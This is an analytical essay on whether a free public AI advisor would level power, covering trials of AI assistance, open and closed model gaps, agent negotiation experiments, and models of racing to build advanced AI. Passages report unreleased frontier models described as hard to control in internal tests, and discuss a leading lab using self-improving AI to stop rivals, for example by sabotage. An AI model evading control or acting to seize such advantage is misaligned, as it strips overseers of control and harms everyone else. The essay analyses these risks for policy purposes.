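Evidence on firms is more relevant to power than test scores are. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025), a set of experiments in online retail, compared the effect of AI on sales for large and small sellers. The estimated effect was often larger for smaller and newer sellers, but there was little statistical evidence of a real difference.

Equal percentage gains widen the absolute gap between people who start out unequal. If AI raises everyone's sales by 10%, a seller with $1 million in sales gains $100,000 and one with $10,000 gains $1,000. The ratio between their sales stays the same, but the small seller is at a greater disadvantage where the dollar difference matters, such as in bidding for a shop lease or an advertising slot.

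The Alibaba trial also bears on disputes, because the chats were about refunds, returns and complaints. With the assistant, staff found the problem faster and customers were happier on average, but customers were just as likely to return with the same problem within three days. Ni and colleagues explain that Alibaba's rules set out what staff could offer, and that the assistant did not change those rules. Customers also wrote shorter messages, sent fewer pictures and more often simply agreed with what the staff member wrote. The AI, which only the company had, made customers more satisfied with the process without making their problems any more likely to go away, so user satisfaction may be a poor way to judge an advice scheme.

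A benefits office or a housing court works within similar limits. An advisor can help a claimant find every payment she is entitled to, which may be worth a great deal if she didn't know about them, but it can't authorize the official to pay more. *AI and jobs* finds that AI reliably speeds up legal writing, but faster writing helps both sides. Self-represented lawsuits in American federal courts have increased with hardly any increase in clear wins, which fits this pattern, although this evidence doesn't come from a randomized experiment.

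Sharp and colleagues add that people will depend on AI unevenly. Those with few alternatives will probably rely on it the most, so errors and outages will hurt them most. If the service fails on the day of the hearing, the tenant may have no other source of advice, while the landlord can still phone its attorney.

### Better work and more power

Nearly all of these trials measured how well people did their own work. None of the Argentine participants had to compete against the other education group. For fairness, Cruces and colleagues paid bonuses by ranking people only against others with similar education and the same access to AI. In a job market, the two groups would compete, and an employer might still prefer the candidate with the degree even if both could write equally good emails.

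The Kenyan businesses did compete, but mostly with shops outside the trial. If a cybercafe with the advisor draws customers from one down the road without it, the trial records a gain. If both had the advisor, they might both buy gaming accessories and end up with the same customers as before. A trial that gives advice to a few hundred people across a country can't measure what happens when everybody gets it.

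Direct contests are rarer in this research. Cruces and colleagues mention Roldan's study of a university debating competition, in which stronger debaters gained more from AI than weaker ones. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), groups of three players, all with the same AI, traded coloured chips that were worth different amounts to each player. In an earlier study with the same rules, groups without AI achieved about 54% of the possible gains from trade. The AI did better than this when it played against copies of itself, so it was superhuman in this small game.

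When all three players could consult the AI as an advisor, they did almost no better than groups without AI. They asked for its help with only about half of their offers, and changed its recommended offer almost 30% of the time. Groups reached about 62% with an agent that made the moves for them, though this could be chance after accounting for the comparison with the other versions. Much of the extra gain went to players who hadn't used the agent but received better offers from those who had. Even so, more players preferred the advisor, often because they wanted to stay in control. The game rewarded trades that benefited everyone, so we can learn little from it about a fight over who keeps a flat.

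Most of the systems in these trials are old. The Kenyan owners had GPT-4, the Alibaba staff used a model from 2023 or early 2024, and even the Argentine participants had one far behind those of late 2026. Better models should reduce the harm from bad suggestions, and people may trust and use them more, but gaps may not keep shrinking. Cruces and colleagues cite a theoretical model by Benzell and Myers in which inequality can fall and then rise, or the reverse, as AI improves. Much of the evidence for levelling also comes from studies in which people used AI as a tool, and Sharp and colleagues doubt that the effect would persist with agents that run whole workflows by themselves.

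A more direct test would be to give the same current model to every landlord and tenant at some randomly chosen courthouses and not at others. Researchers would have to record which tenants kept their homes and on what terms, including those who never used the model, and then track local rents for a few years.

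## How far private AI stays ahead of the public version, and what the gap is worth

The trials in schools and workplaces gave everyone in the treated group the same AI. Under a real scheme, a tenant would have the public advisor, while her landlord would have the public advisor plus any better AI he could get through money or connections. How much this hurts her depends on the size of the landlord's lead and on how often a lead of that size decides a dispute. Researchers can measure parts of the lead quite well, but its value is harder to estimate because in most of the experiments AI agents only haggle over prices.

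### Where a private lead comes from

Sharp and colleagues sort the inequalities between users of AI agents into availability, quality and quantity. The same headings work for advisors.

A developer has a lead in availability when its staff, and any outsiders it lets in, can use a model it has not released to the public. Meta's proposal for early access, which also includes engineers from the labs, would let the US government share this lead.

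For Sharp and colleagues, an AI agent's quality includes its speed, reliability, access to tools and "disposition", such as how aggressively it bargains, as well as how clever the model is. Some of this depends on how much computing power goes into each answer. Under Meta's plan to pair a free tier with an auction for extra computing, two people could ask the same model the same question and get answers of different quality. Sharp and colleagues expect premium tiers to sell stronger reasoning and faster responses, but think that where those gains taper off, a "good-enough" tier may do for most everyday uses.

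Quantity means the number of copies someone can run. Many copies can make up for a weaker model. Sharp and colleagues cite studies in which several limited agents did better than a single more advanced one, especially when the agents used different models, prompts or tools. But near-identical copies tend to repeat each other, and adding more of them soon stops helping. A landlord that runs a hundred copies of the public advisor can handle a hundred cases at once, but may not get much better advice on any one of them.

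Private data and better tools give their owners an advantage even when everyone has the same model. The landlord has its old case files, and a company with many customers can use their data to improve its AI, which attracts more customers. Access to tools often depends on other companies. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026) describes how websites block or slow down people's AI agents, often in secret, under rules the sites wrote to keep out malicious bots. The researchers see a legal standard forming in Amazon's lawsuit against the AI company Perplexity that would require an agent to have the website's permission as well as its user's. This is a bigger problem for agents than for advisors, whose users can click the buttons themselves, but an advisor that can't read rental listings will still struggle to tell a tenant whether her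 rent is too high.

Releasing the best model to everyone would remove only the advantage of having access to a better model. The landlord would still have more computing power, more running copies of the model and its own files.

### How large the gap was in late 2026

The best public data compare open-weight models with the closed models that companies sell. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) finds the first day a publicly available closed model matched an open model's score. On 3 December 2026, the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi's score 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

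The lag grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open model. Kimi was only 64 days behind when its weights came out in November. An average over a longer period is steadier. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the best open models averaged 8 points behind the best closed ones in the first months of 2026, on an index that combines many tests into one scale. That is about the distance from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. The uncertainty range for a single model is often more than 10 points wide, so a comparison of any two models is not very reliable.

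The lag also depends on the kind of task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects the group's estimates for different fields, including Barry's estimate for computer security in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares models by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by the time a skilled person needs. *How far behind are open models?* separates tests with public questions from tests with secret ones.

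| What the figure measures | Date | How far open models trailed |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score (Raschka) | December 2026 | 3 months |
| Overall score, average (Epoch AI) | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Length of task (Mozilla) | September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| Computer security (Barry) | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly (Epoch AI) | September 2026 | About 7 months |
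| Tests with public questions (*How far behind are open models?*) | After January 2025 | 4 to 6 months |
| Tests with secret questions (*How far behind are open models?*) | After January 2025 | 8 to 10 months |

The difference between the last two rows suggests that the usual scores overstate how good open models are, probably because developers can tune a model to questions they have seen. None of the rows covers legal advice. Mozilla, which campaigns for open technology, says either kind of model is good enough for tasks of less than eight hours. Much of the legal work a tenant needs would take a good lawyer less time than that.

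A designer can use these figures to estimate how much people would lose if they had to rely on open weights. They don't measure the private lead, because the public baseline need not be an open model. The baseline is higher if a host gives everyone its best product, and lower if people run the model at home so that no host can read their questions. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer's graphics card match the frontier after a year or less.

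The private lead also depends on the best AI anyone has, which the public probably can't use. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported for Axios in November that Anthropic and OpenAI both have unreleased models "far more powerful" than their public ones, citing more than two dozen sources familiar with their internal debates. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped solve hundreds of mathematical problems.

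Mills doesn't quantify this gap in months or points, and Raschka notes that labs may have reached a given score privately before they released anything. The true private lead is therefore longer than three months by an unknown amount. The public may also never get the best models. According to Mills, people at both companies are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, though outsiders might still benefit through products for science or business.

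But Mills's sources say these models are difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. A company that can't trust its best model's advice has less of an advantage than the model's test scores suggest, although it may be in more danger.

### Project Deal

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) is the closest thing to a direct test of a private lead. It was a market in which AI agents traded the belongings of 69 Anthropic employees. In December 2025, Claude interviewed each volunteer for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should bargain. Everyone got $100 to spend. The agents then posted offers, haggled and closed deals on the company's Slack without consulting the people they represented.

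Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel, with the same people and the same goods. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model at the time. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. Participants didn't know about the different models, or which market was real, until they had filled in a survey. The real market was one of the two that used only Opus. It produced 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and people brought in their goods and exchanged them.

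For the same item, sellers with an Opus agent got $2.68 more on average than sellers with a Haiku agent, and buyers with an Opus agent paid $2.45 less. The average price was about $20 (the median was $12), so the better agent was worth 12 or 13% of the average price. Opus users also closed about two more deals each. One broken folding bike, with the same seller and buyer, went for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

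People with the weaker agent apparently did not notice. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated the fairness of Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one of the mixed markets and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the set of deals Opus made for them and 11 preferred Haiku's. That split could easily be chance, but it doesn't prove that nobody could tell the difference.

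But the survey let these participants compare their results from all four markets, which real customers can't do. A tenant who accepts a slightly worse settlement, for example, never sees the one a better advisor would have got her. A host that relies on user complaints to learn of a private lead may therefore not learn of it for a very long time.

The experiment was small, and the traders were colleagues who had volunteered, some of whom told their agents to be nice. Anthropic also warns that, because the agents chose their own deals, its estimates of the price effects may be too high if Opus found better trading opportunities. The company also has an interest in showing that its best model is worth having.

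The gap it tested was realistic, though. On Epoch AI's index, Opus 4.5 scores about 7 points higher than Haiku 4.5, slightly less than the average gap between the best closed and open models in early 2026. The lead would probably have been worth less if the models had only given advice, since people would have done the haggling themselves and ignored some of that advice, as many players in the chip-trading game did.

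### When the better model wins less

In other experiments, the advantage ranged from large to none. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), agents negotiated over electronics, vehicles and property at realistic prices. Compared with deals between two copies of DeepSeek-R1, one of the stronger models tested, weaker models selling to DeepSeek-R1 got 9.5% less on average, and 14% less in the worst case. Weaker models buying from it paid only about 2% more.

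A tenant negotiating her rent is a buyer, so she might lose little. If her rent were $1,500 a month, 2% would be $30 a month. But a landlord who gained that much on each of 5,000 flats would collect an extra $1.8 million a year, and could spend some of it on a better agent.

Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. When both models came from the same company, the stronger one earned more. GPT-5.2 made an average profit of $931 when it sold to the smaller GPT-5-mini, while GPT-5-mini made $680 when it sold to GPT-5.2. Between companies, capability was a poor predictor of profit. Alibaba's flagship, Qwen3-Max, kept only 27% of the gains when it sold to the flagships of the other two companies. Liang and Xu can't say why, but the result suggests that bargaining style, which Sharp and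 colleagues call disposition, can matter more than intelligence.

The instructions had more effect on the split than the model did. Each agent's prompt stated how much both sides would lose by delay. Liang and Xu's experimental factors together accounted for only about 15% of the variation in the split. Differences in stated patience explained 90% of that share, and capability explained 8%. A tenant who is three months behind on her rent is weak in this respect, whichever advisor she has. Liang and Xu point out that an agent's owner can tell it to be patient even when delay is expensive. In their experiment, however, both sides knew and accepted the stated figures, and a landlord who has the court file may not believe that the tenant can wait.

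Giving GPT-5.2 more compute for reasoning shortened negotiations but didn't change how the two sides split the gains. This is mildly reassuring if extra compute is to be auctioned, though the effect could differ when only one side can afford it.

*MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (Oh, Aghazada and colleagues, 2026) found no consistent link between a model's size and its results under standard prompting. The study scored AI buyers on the price, on how far they moved the seller, and on whether they got the product they wanted. The old GPT-3.5 did about as well as GPT-4o. The larger of OpenAI's two open models, six times the size of the smaller, scored almost the same as the smaller one when haggling over one product, but clearly better when it could choose among several.

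Oh and colleagues then had the agents estimate the seller's costs and calculate their own gains before each offer. In negotiations over a single product, this raised GPT-4o's score from 1.13 to 1.66, a larger gain than the gap between most of the models. A public host could build such instructions into its advisor for everyone at almost no cost. But stronger models used the method better, which made the link between capability and results much clearer. If everyone learns to get the most out of their AI, having a weaker model may be a bigger disadvantage than it is now.

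The clearest argument for a good public baseline is that the weakest models make serious mistakes. In Liang and Xu's experiment, the lowest group of models agreed to contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for the middle group and none for the flagships. Two older models without reasoning abilities caused nearly all of these failures. One of the weakest buyers in Zhu and colleagues' study exceeded its owner's budget in about 12% of cases, compared with under 2% for DeepSeek-R1. Giving the public an advisor good enough to avoid such mistakes probably helps people more than closing the last three months of the gap.

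Haggling also limits what the better side can win. If the buyer will pay at most $65 and the seller will accept no less than $38, even a brilliant negotiator can gain only $27 over a poor one. The bargaining experiments may therefore understate what a lead is worth in all-or-nothing contests, such as a court case over who keeps a flat or an attempt to hack into a network.

### What a small lead is worth when the winner takes everything

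Contest functions, which convert each side's strength into a chance of winning, give a rough idea of what the gap is worth. Suppose two sides have equal resources, but one has advice worth 12 and the other has advice worth 10. In Tullock's formula with an exponent of 1, the better-advised side wins 12 ÷ 22, or 54.5%, of the time. With an exponent of 4, which leaves less to luck, the strengths become 20,736 and 10,000, and that side wins 67.5% of the time.

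Repetition makes a small edge much more valuable. For example, two parties might compete for the 101 seats of a parliament, with a separate and equal contest for each seat.

| How decisive each contest is | Chance of winning one seat | Chance of winning a majority |
|---|---|---|
| Strengths as they are | 54.5% | About 82% |
| Strengths to the fourth power | 67.5% | Over 99.9% |

The true figures in the last column would be lower because real districts aren't independent. A scandal, for example, can cost a party votes everywhere. Still, a lead that hardly matters in one eviction case could matter a great deal to a party, an army or a company involved in many contests at once.

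The same lead adds little where resources are already unequal. The landlord with 80 units of resources beats the tenant with 20 units 80% of the time when their advice is equally good, and 82.8% of the time when the landlord's advice is worth 12 and the tenant's is worth 10. Giving this tenant an advisor as good as the landlord's would therefore help her less than a modest amount of legal aid. The private lead matters most between sides that are otherwise evenly matched, such as rival parties, competing firms or two governments.

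Nobody knows how to convert a lead of 8 points on Epoch's index, or of three months, into a ratio like 12 to 10. The conversion probably differs for every kind of dispute.

### Whether cheap models catch up

Hans Gundlach, Jayson Lynch and Neil Thompson of MIT expect leads in quality to shrink. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy summarises their argument in a 2026 brief, *Why "Meek," Low-Budget Models Could Soon Match High-Budget Performance*. They compare a developer whose spending on computing grows 3.6-fold every year with a "meek" one that always spends $1,000 on training. The bigger spender pulls ahead at first. But each additional dollar improves its model by less, while better chips and algorithms help both developers, so the gap in performance eventually narrows.

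The brief gives a doubling time of about eight months for algorithms and about two years for chips, which together let a fixed budget do four times as much every year. The big spender also increases its spending 3.6-fold, so its effective computing grows about fourteenfold, close to two quadruplings. This simplified example assumes that both models start with 64 avoidable mistakes in a thousand answers and that each quadrupling halves that number, which is an invented rate.

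| Year | Mistakes, fixed budget | Mistakes, growing budget | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64 | 64 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 32 | 16 | 16 | 2 |
| 2 | 16 | 4 | 12 | 4 |
| 3 | 8 | 1 | 7 | 8 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.25 | 3.75 | 16 |

The difference peaks after a year and then falls, as the MIT researchers predict. A tenant who asks twenty questions would soon hardly notice which model she was using. But the ratio keeps growing, and the outcome of some contests depends on the ratio. An attacker needs only one mistake in a defender's code, so a defender with 4 mistakes left is much worse off than one with an average of 0.25.

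Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson make an exception for adversarial contests of this sort, where a small difference in performance can have large effects, though they say the gains may diminish even there once both sides approach perfect play. They are also unsure whether their model holds for new ways of building AI, or for systems that train on artificial data or on data chosen as they learn, because such systems could learn skills beyond imitating people. Current systems may already fall outside the model, since Mills describes reinforcement learning, in which an AI learns by trial and error, as one of the main methods behind the recent rapid progress.

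Measurements don't yet show open models catching up with closed ones. Epoch AI put the lag at three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026, and Raschka's figure for December is about three. Mozilla is more optimistic, estimating that the length of task a model can handle doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both trends continued from Mozilla's gap of 4.4 months, open models would catch up in less than a year. That seems unlikely while closed developers can keep spending more.

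Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, describes open models as being in "perpetual catch-up". Once an open model can do a given job, the price of that job collapses, but by then the best closed models can do something more valuable, and many people still pay for them. How much this gap matters depends on the task. There is a limit to how well anyone can fill in a court form, and once the public advisor reaches it, a better private one gives no advantage. Planning an election campaign or breaking into a network has no obvious limit, because the task gets harder as the opponent improves.

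Sharp and colleagues discuss "universal basic agency", the idea that justice entitles everyone to AI agents good enough to be useful, even if some people have better agents or more of them. A public version that met this standard would be enough for tasks where better AI stops helping past some point, but where the result depends on having the better AI, it would be an inadequate check on someone who wants to dominate others.

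Even if the lag stays the same in months, the lead in capability can grow. With the length of tasks AI can handle doubling every 5.5 months, Mozilla's figure of a 4.4-month lag means that closed models handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open models do. If the doubling time fell to 2.2 months, the same lag would mean tasks four times as long. Zuckerberg thinks a self-improving system might get 100 times more intelligence out of the same electricity. If he is right, even the two-month lead that he calls "incredibly valuable" for attracting customers could give a company enough of an advantage to threaten everyone else. Leads of that kind also affect how hard rivals race to get ahead.

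Measuring the private lead by its results would therefore be better. Sharp and colleagues suggest comparing free and premium agents on the same tasks and pitting agents of different quality against each other in controlled contests. A scheme's host could do this every few months with mock rent negotiations, court hearings and security exercises, and publish how often the public advisor loses. The companies would have to let the host test their unreleased models, since no public index covers those.

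## How a public baseline changes the race for private capability

A good public advisor changes what developers gain by spending to stay ahead. It can make a lead less valuable, since customers always have a decent alternative. But it can also bring in more competitors, who start from the public model instead of from nothing, and developers can then charge extra only for their remaining lead over the public model.

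### What rivals spend on a prize

Contest functions give a rough idea of how these effects combine. Under Tullock's formula with an exponent of 1, an extra dollar is worth spending as long as it raises a rival's expected winnings by more than a dollar. If n equal rivals all follow this rule, their total spending is

prize × (n − 1) ÷ n

This is a standard result, which *How Wasteful is Signaling?* (2026) states for costs that rise in proportion to effort.

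| Rivals | Prize | Total spending | Spending per rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100 | 75 | 18.75 |
| 4 | 20 | 15 | 3.75 |
| 20 | 20 | 19 | 0.95 |
| 20 | 100 | 95 | 4.75 |

If wide access cuts the prize from 100 to 20, total spending by four rivals falls from 75 to 15, and increasing the number of rivals to 20 raises it only to 19. But if the prize stays at 100, 20 rivals spend 95 in total. The prize has to fall below about 79 before 20 rivals spend less than the original four did.

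Small leads might also become decisive, which corresponds to a higher exponent. According to *From Monopoly to Competition* (2021), once the exponent reaches 2, rivals together spend as much as the prize is worth, however many of them there are. With a prize of 20, they would spend 20, which is still far below 75, so the size of the prize matters most here.

Twenty serious rivals are also unlikely. As Scott Alexander came to accept, most people can use an open model but can't improve on it. The spending per rival in the third row also might not pay for a single frontier model.

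### Racing when everyone shares the danger

Low spending doesn't make a race safe, because developers can also get ahead by being careless. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, a report that became a journal article in 2016, built a simple model of this. Each team has a random level of ability and chooses how careful to be, from 0 to 1. Its score is its ability minus its care, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works with a probability equal to its care, and otherwise causes a disaster. "Enmity" measures how much a team minds a rival's success, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as a disaster). If nobody knows anyone's ability, including their own, the chance of disaster is

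1 − (range of ability) ÷ (enmity × number of teams)

or zero if that is negative. Enmity plays the role of the prize, because it is what a team gains by winning instead of letting someone else win. A public baseline should lower it, since the losers would still get a good advisor.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the period in which AI goes from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. Each lab devotes a constant share of its computing to making AI more capable. Arriving early improves its odds of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab ruins them all. Gan sets up the model so that three racing labs match a borrowed scenario, in which the period takes 18 months at full speed and carries an assumed 75% risk of catastrophe. Given that starting point, the best common limit on research for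 all three labs would stretch the period to 69 months and cut the risk to 6%. With neither a prize for speed nor a common limit, the period would last 55 months and the risk would be 12%.

Gan also calculates how much a month's delay must reduce the danger before a lab will accept it. A higher figure means the lab races harder. The figures below are for the four cases from the spending example, with the range of ability set to 1 and Gan's other assumptions unchanged.

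| Rivals and prize | Chance of disaster (Armstrong and colleagues) | Cut in danger a lab demands for a month's delay (Gan) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 rivals, full prize | 75% | 10.6% |
| 4 rivals, a fifth of the prize | 0% | 3.9% |
| 20 rivals, a fifth of the prize | 75% | 9.2% |
| 20 rivals, full prize | 95% | 23.6% |

In the third row, spending would fall to a quarter of its starting level, but the danger would be the same or nearly the same. A team with one chance in 20 of winning loses little by being careless, because its carelessness only matters if it wins. In Gan's model, each of 20 labs takes into account only a twentieth of the danger it creates.

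That second result depends on how the danger grows with the number of labs. Gan's main version divides a fixed amount of danger among them. If each lab instead adds the same amount of danger, the prize pushes each lab hardest when there are three labs, and less as more join. Total risk still rises with each added lab, at least up to five, the most Gan tested.

### Which kind of prize has to shrink

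*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that advance their technology until they choose to stop for good. Danger comes only from developing the technology, so it ends when both have stopped. A disaster would wipe out both firms' profits, so each firm compares the risk of disaster with the percentage by which further progress would raise its profit.

Because only the percentage matters, a public advisor that took 80% of both the leader's and the follower's profits would not slow this race. The same is true in Gan's model if the prize and everything else the labs could lose shrink together. To slow the race, a baseline has to reduce the reward for being ahead by more than it reduces what a developer earns anyway.

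In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, two firms that are tied stop once the danger rate reaches 0.3 if customers don't care who is ahead, but may continue until it reaches 0.8 if customers care moderately. A public baseline that made customers care more about small differences between firms could therefore make the race more dangerous.

### What a lead earns in practice

In an essay for Meta, Zuckerberg writes that AI is probably the most competitive industry in history and that rivals copy innovations within months. He still places a high value on a two-month lead.

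Sales data support him. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, followed models on OpenRouter, a marketplace where app developers can easily switch between models. A leading model loses half its share of revenue within twelve weeks of its launch period, mostly to newer models from rivals. But a lead pays well while it lasts. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a developer level with its two main rivals has 27% of the revenue, and that a lead equal to about three and a half months of progress raises this to 46%. By the same formula, a two-month lead gives a share of about 37%.

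Better open models reduce this reward only slightly. Between early 2024 and May 2026, the best open model closed about half of its gap to the frontier. Zhang and colleagues estimate that another improvement of that size would raise the share held by buyers' alternatives to the big closed developers from 19% to 39%. Each of the three big developers would then start at about 20%, and the same lead of three and a half months would raise the leader's share to 37%. The gain from the lead would fall from 19 percentage points to 16, but it would rise from 69% to 81% of the developer's starting revenue. The smaller gain in percentage points slows the race a little in Tullock's formula, while the larger gain relative to starting revenue speeds it up in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

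These buyers switch more readily than most. The data exclude large companies with negotiated contracts and the developers' own consumer apps. In programming, which makes up half of the classified traffic, a leading model's average share falls from 4.3% soon after launch to 0.5% about a year later, but in legal work it rises from 2.1% to 2.8%. Few legal customers seem to want the newest model, so a free legal advisor for tenants would probably have little effect on the race, which is mostly for other customers.

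### Copying, and rules that require release

Zuckerberg defends distillation (training one model on another's answers) on the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe". Competitors can train on the answers of any advisor that everyone can question, even without access to its weights. This helps them catch up, but it also gives a developer a reason to delay releasing its best model or to offer the public a weaker one.

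A government could respond by requiring developers to release every new model immediately. Gan offers the best theoretical support for such a rule. If every lab published its findings about capability at once, no lab could get ahead, and each lab's research would bring the danger closer for all of them equally. The labs would then slow down on their own to the pace of the 69-month common limit. Gan warns that real releases come with delays, that labs keep some research private, and that foreign rivals can read what they publish. Giving everyone an account with an advisor doesn't make these findings public, so this result gives little support to hosted access.

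The labs in this model slow down by cutting research from half of their computing to 0.06%. Gan assumes that the supply of computing keeps growing anyway, but in reality investors pay for much of it because they hope for a lead. Zhang and colleagues calculate that a model costing between $100 million and $1 billion to train must reach annualized revenue of roughly $300 million to $3 billion within a month of launch to repay that cost. That would be hard if competitors could sell the same model from the first day. For models that are already open, the cheapest outside host typically charges about a quarter of the developer's own price. Compulsory open release would therefore probably reduce private investment considerably, and a government that wanted the public baseline to keep improving might have to pay for the training itself.

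A rule that covered only finished models would have a weaker effect on investment and the lead, because developers also own the data, methods and infrastructure they use to build the next model. Zhang and colleagues find that a model loses about 96% of its value in a year, while a developer's lead in overall capability closes by only 40 to 50%. The leading developer could publish each model on time and still be the first to have the next one.

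Developers could also hide their progress. If the duty to release began when a company sold a model, the company could keep its best one for its own researchers. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), another paper by Fudenberg and Koh, suggests that this would make the race harder to stop. In its model, two firms can slow down and speed up again, and under some conditions each holds back as long as the other does. But a firm whose progress stays hidden for a while can build a larger lead before its rival reacts, which makes cheating more tempting. In *Racing to Ruin*, both firms stop by a definite point if each immediately sees the other stop. If they find out too slowly, there is an equilibrium in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain.

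More openness doesn't help in every model. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, if four teams know each other's abilities, the chance of disaster in the full-prize case rises from 75% to 80%, because a leader with a close rival takes less care in order to stay ahead. These teams choose only once, so none can reward a rival's restraint. Firms that can respond to each other have more to gain from openness, but they also need some trust. Fudenberg and Koh find that at moderate levels of trust, faster news can at first make things worse, because each firm prefers to wait for proof that the other has stopped before stopping itself.

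Warnings about danger can also speed up rivals. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a lab that can warn defenders about a dangerous capability only once it has evidence of it, so the warning also shows competitors how far the lab has got. In the model, some competitors respond by investing sooner, so the most advanced labs keep quiet more often. Paying labs to report produces more warnings, but also makes each one more likely to prompt a rival to invest sooner. Adding a confidential channel that reaches fewer people can greatly reduce that reaction.

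A rule that applies only to models on sale encourages secrecy, while one that applies to every internal model discourages investment. A workable compromise might be to give inspectors confidential access to internal models as soon as staff start using them, and to require public release later. That would give developers some time to earn their money back without letting them build a secret lead.

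### When AI improves itself

A company that uses its AI for research benefits from a better model even if it never sells that model. A free public advisor competes for the company's customers, but it doesn't make the private model any less useful for building the next one. A public baseline therefore weakens the incentive to pursue self-improvement less than it weakens any other incentive to develop private AI.

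Accelerating progress can also make short leads much larger. In Gan's full-speed scenario, the labs take about 15 of the 18 months to get halfway. At the start, a three-month lead is about 4% of the distance. When the leader finishes, a lab three months behind is only halfway, and a lab one month behind is about three quarters of the way. These figures assume that research becomes ten times as productive over the period. Zuckerberg writes that the simplest way to keep a balance would be for several labs to reach self-improvement around the same time. If progress accelerates like this, they might have to reach it within weeks of each other.

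The slower lab would still finish three months later, so even a large lead might not be permanent. It could become permanent if progress kept accelerating after that, or if the leader used those months to stop the others, for instance by sabotaging their data centres or buying up the supply of chips. A public advisor based on last quarter's model would be a poor defence against either.

Releasing the self-improving system on the same day would remove the leader's exclusive access. But whoever had the most computing power could still improve it fastest, and the careless developer in Alexander's essay would get it too if he had a data centre. A limit on the speed of research would protect the baseline more directly if it applied to everyone. In Gan's model, if only one of three labs slows to the coordinated pace, the other two cut research only from 50% to 35% of their computing, and the world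 gets about a quarter of the safety benefit of a common limit. Zuckerberg argues that any lab that holds back from self-improvement will fall behind, which gives labs a reason not to slow down first. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed in September 2026, commits them to safety controls and audits but, as Gan points out, doesn't limit the speed of research.

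## Harmful uses of unrestricted advice, and whether defenders keep up

Few developers can join a race for the best AI, because each needs a data centre. Far more people want to rob, hack or kill others, and a public advisor would reach every one of them who has a phone. Supporters of wide access expect everyone else to use the same advisor to hold these people back. That can work between a tenant and her landlord, because each can see what the other does and respond. It works less well when one person can do enormous harm before anyone can respond.

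### Information hazards

In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) named this kind of danger an "information hazard", which he defined as a risk that arises from the spread, or potential spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. A better advisor would reduce the harm from false information, which can also kill people, but would make information hazards worse.

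A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, when a well-prepared person can work out the details without help. An attention hazard arises when someone points to a dangerous fact that is already public. Bostrom explains that a person who wants to do harm faces a vast number of possible methods, and anyone who singles out the promising ones saves them much of the search.

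A superhuman advisor's main skill is picking the best plan out of many, so it could create an attention hazard even if every fact in its answer came from a public library. That makes "it's all on the internet anyway" a weak defence of answering everything. Refusals can create the same hazard. Bostrom warns that clumsy attempts to hide an idea suggest to an adversary that the idea is valuable. If an advisor discusses nine of someone's ten plans and refuses the tenth, that person learns which one to pursue.

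Calling something an information hazard isn't enough to justify refusing to share it. Bostrom also counts the risk that a competitor learns something useful, and in that sense a tenant's knowledge of her rights is an information hazard to her landlord.

### When one person can harm many

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom imagines a world where physics allows anyone to make a nuclear bomb from household materials. Keeping the method secret would fail because other scientists would rediscover it, and banning the materials would fail for a long time because they are everywhere. Bostrom expects that many cities would be destroyed, some by people who wanted to see what would happen. He considers it lucky that real nuclear weapons need material that is very hard to produce.

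Bostrom's hypothesis is that at some level of technology, civilisation is extremely likely to be devastated unless the world changes how it governs itself. Today, states can't reliably stop individuals from acting in secret, and no institution can reliably solve global problems. People's motives also vary widely, and a few people, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. He considers the hypothesis an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

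As an example with invented numbers, suppose a billion people use the advisor and 100 of them, or one in ten million, want to kill as many people as possible. If each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 1%. If the advisor raises each person's chance to 1 in 100, that rises to about 63%. Most humans are good, as Altman told Levy, and the other 999,999,900 users in this example are harmless, but they reduce the danger only if they can stop an attack or limit the damage.

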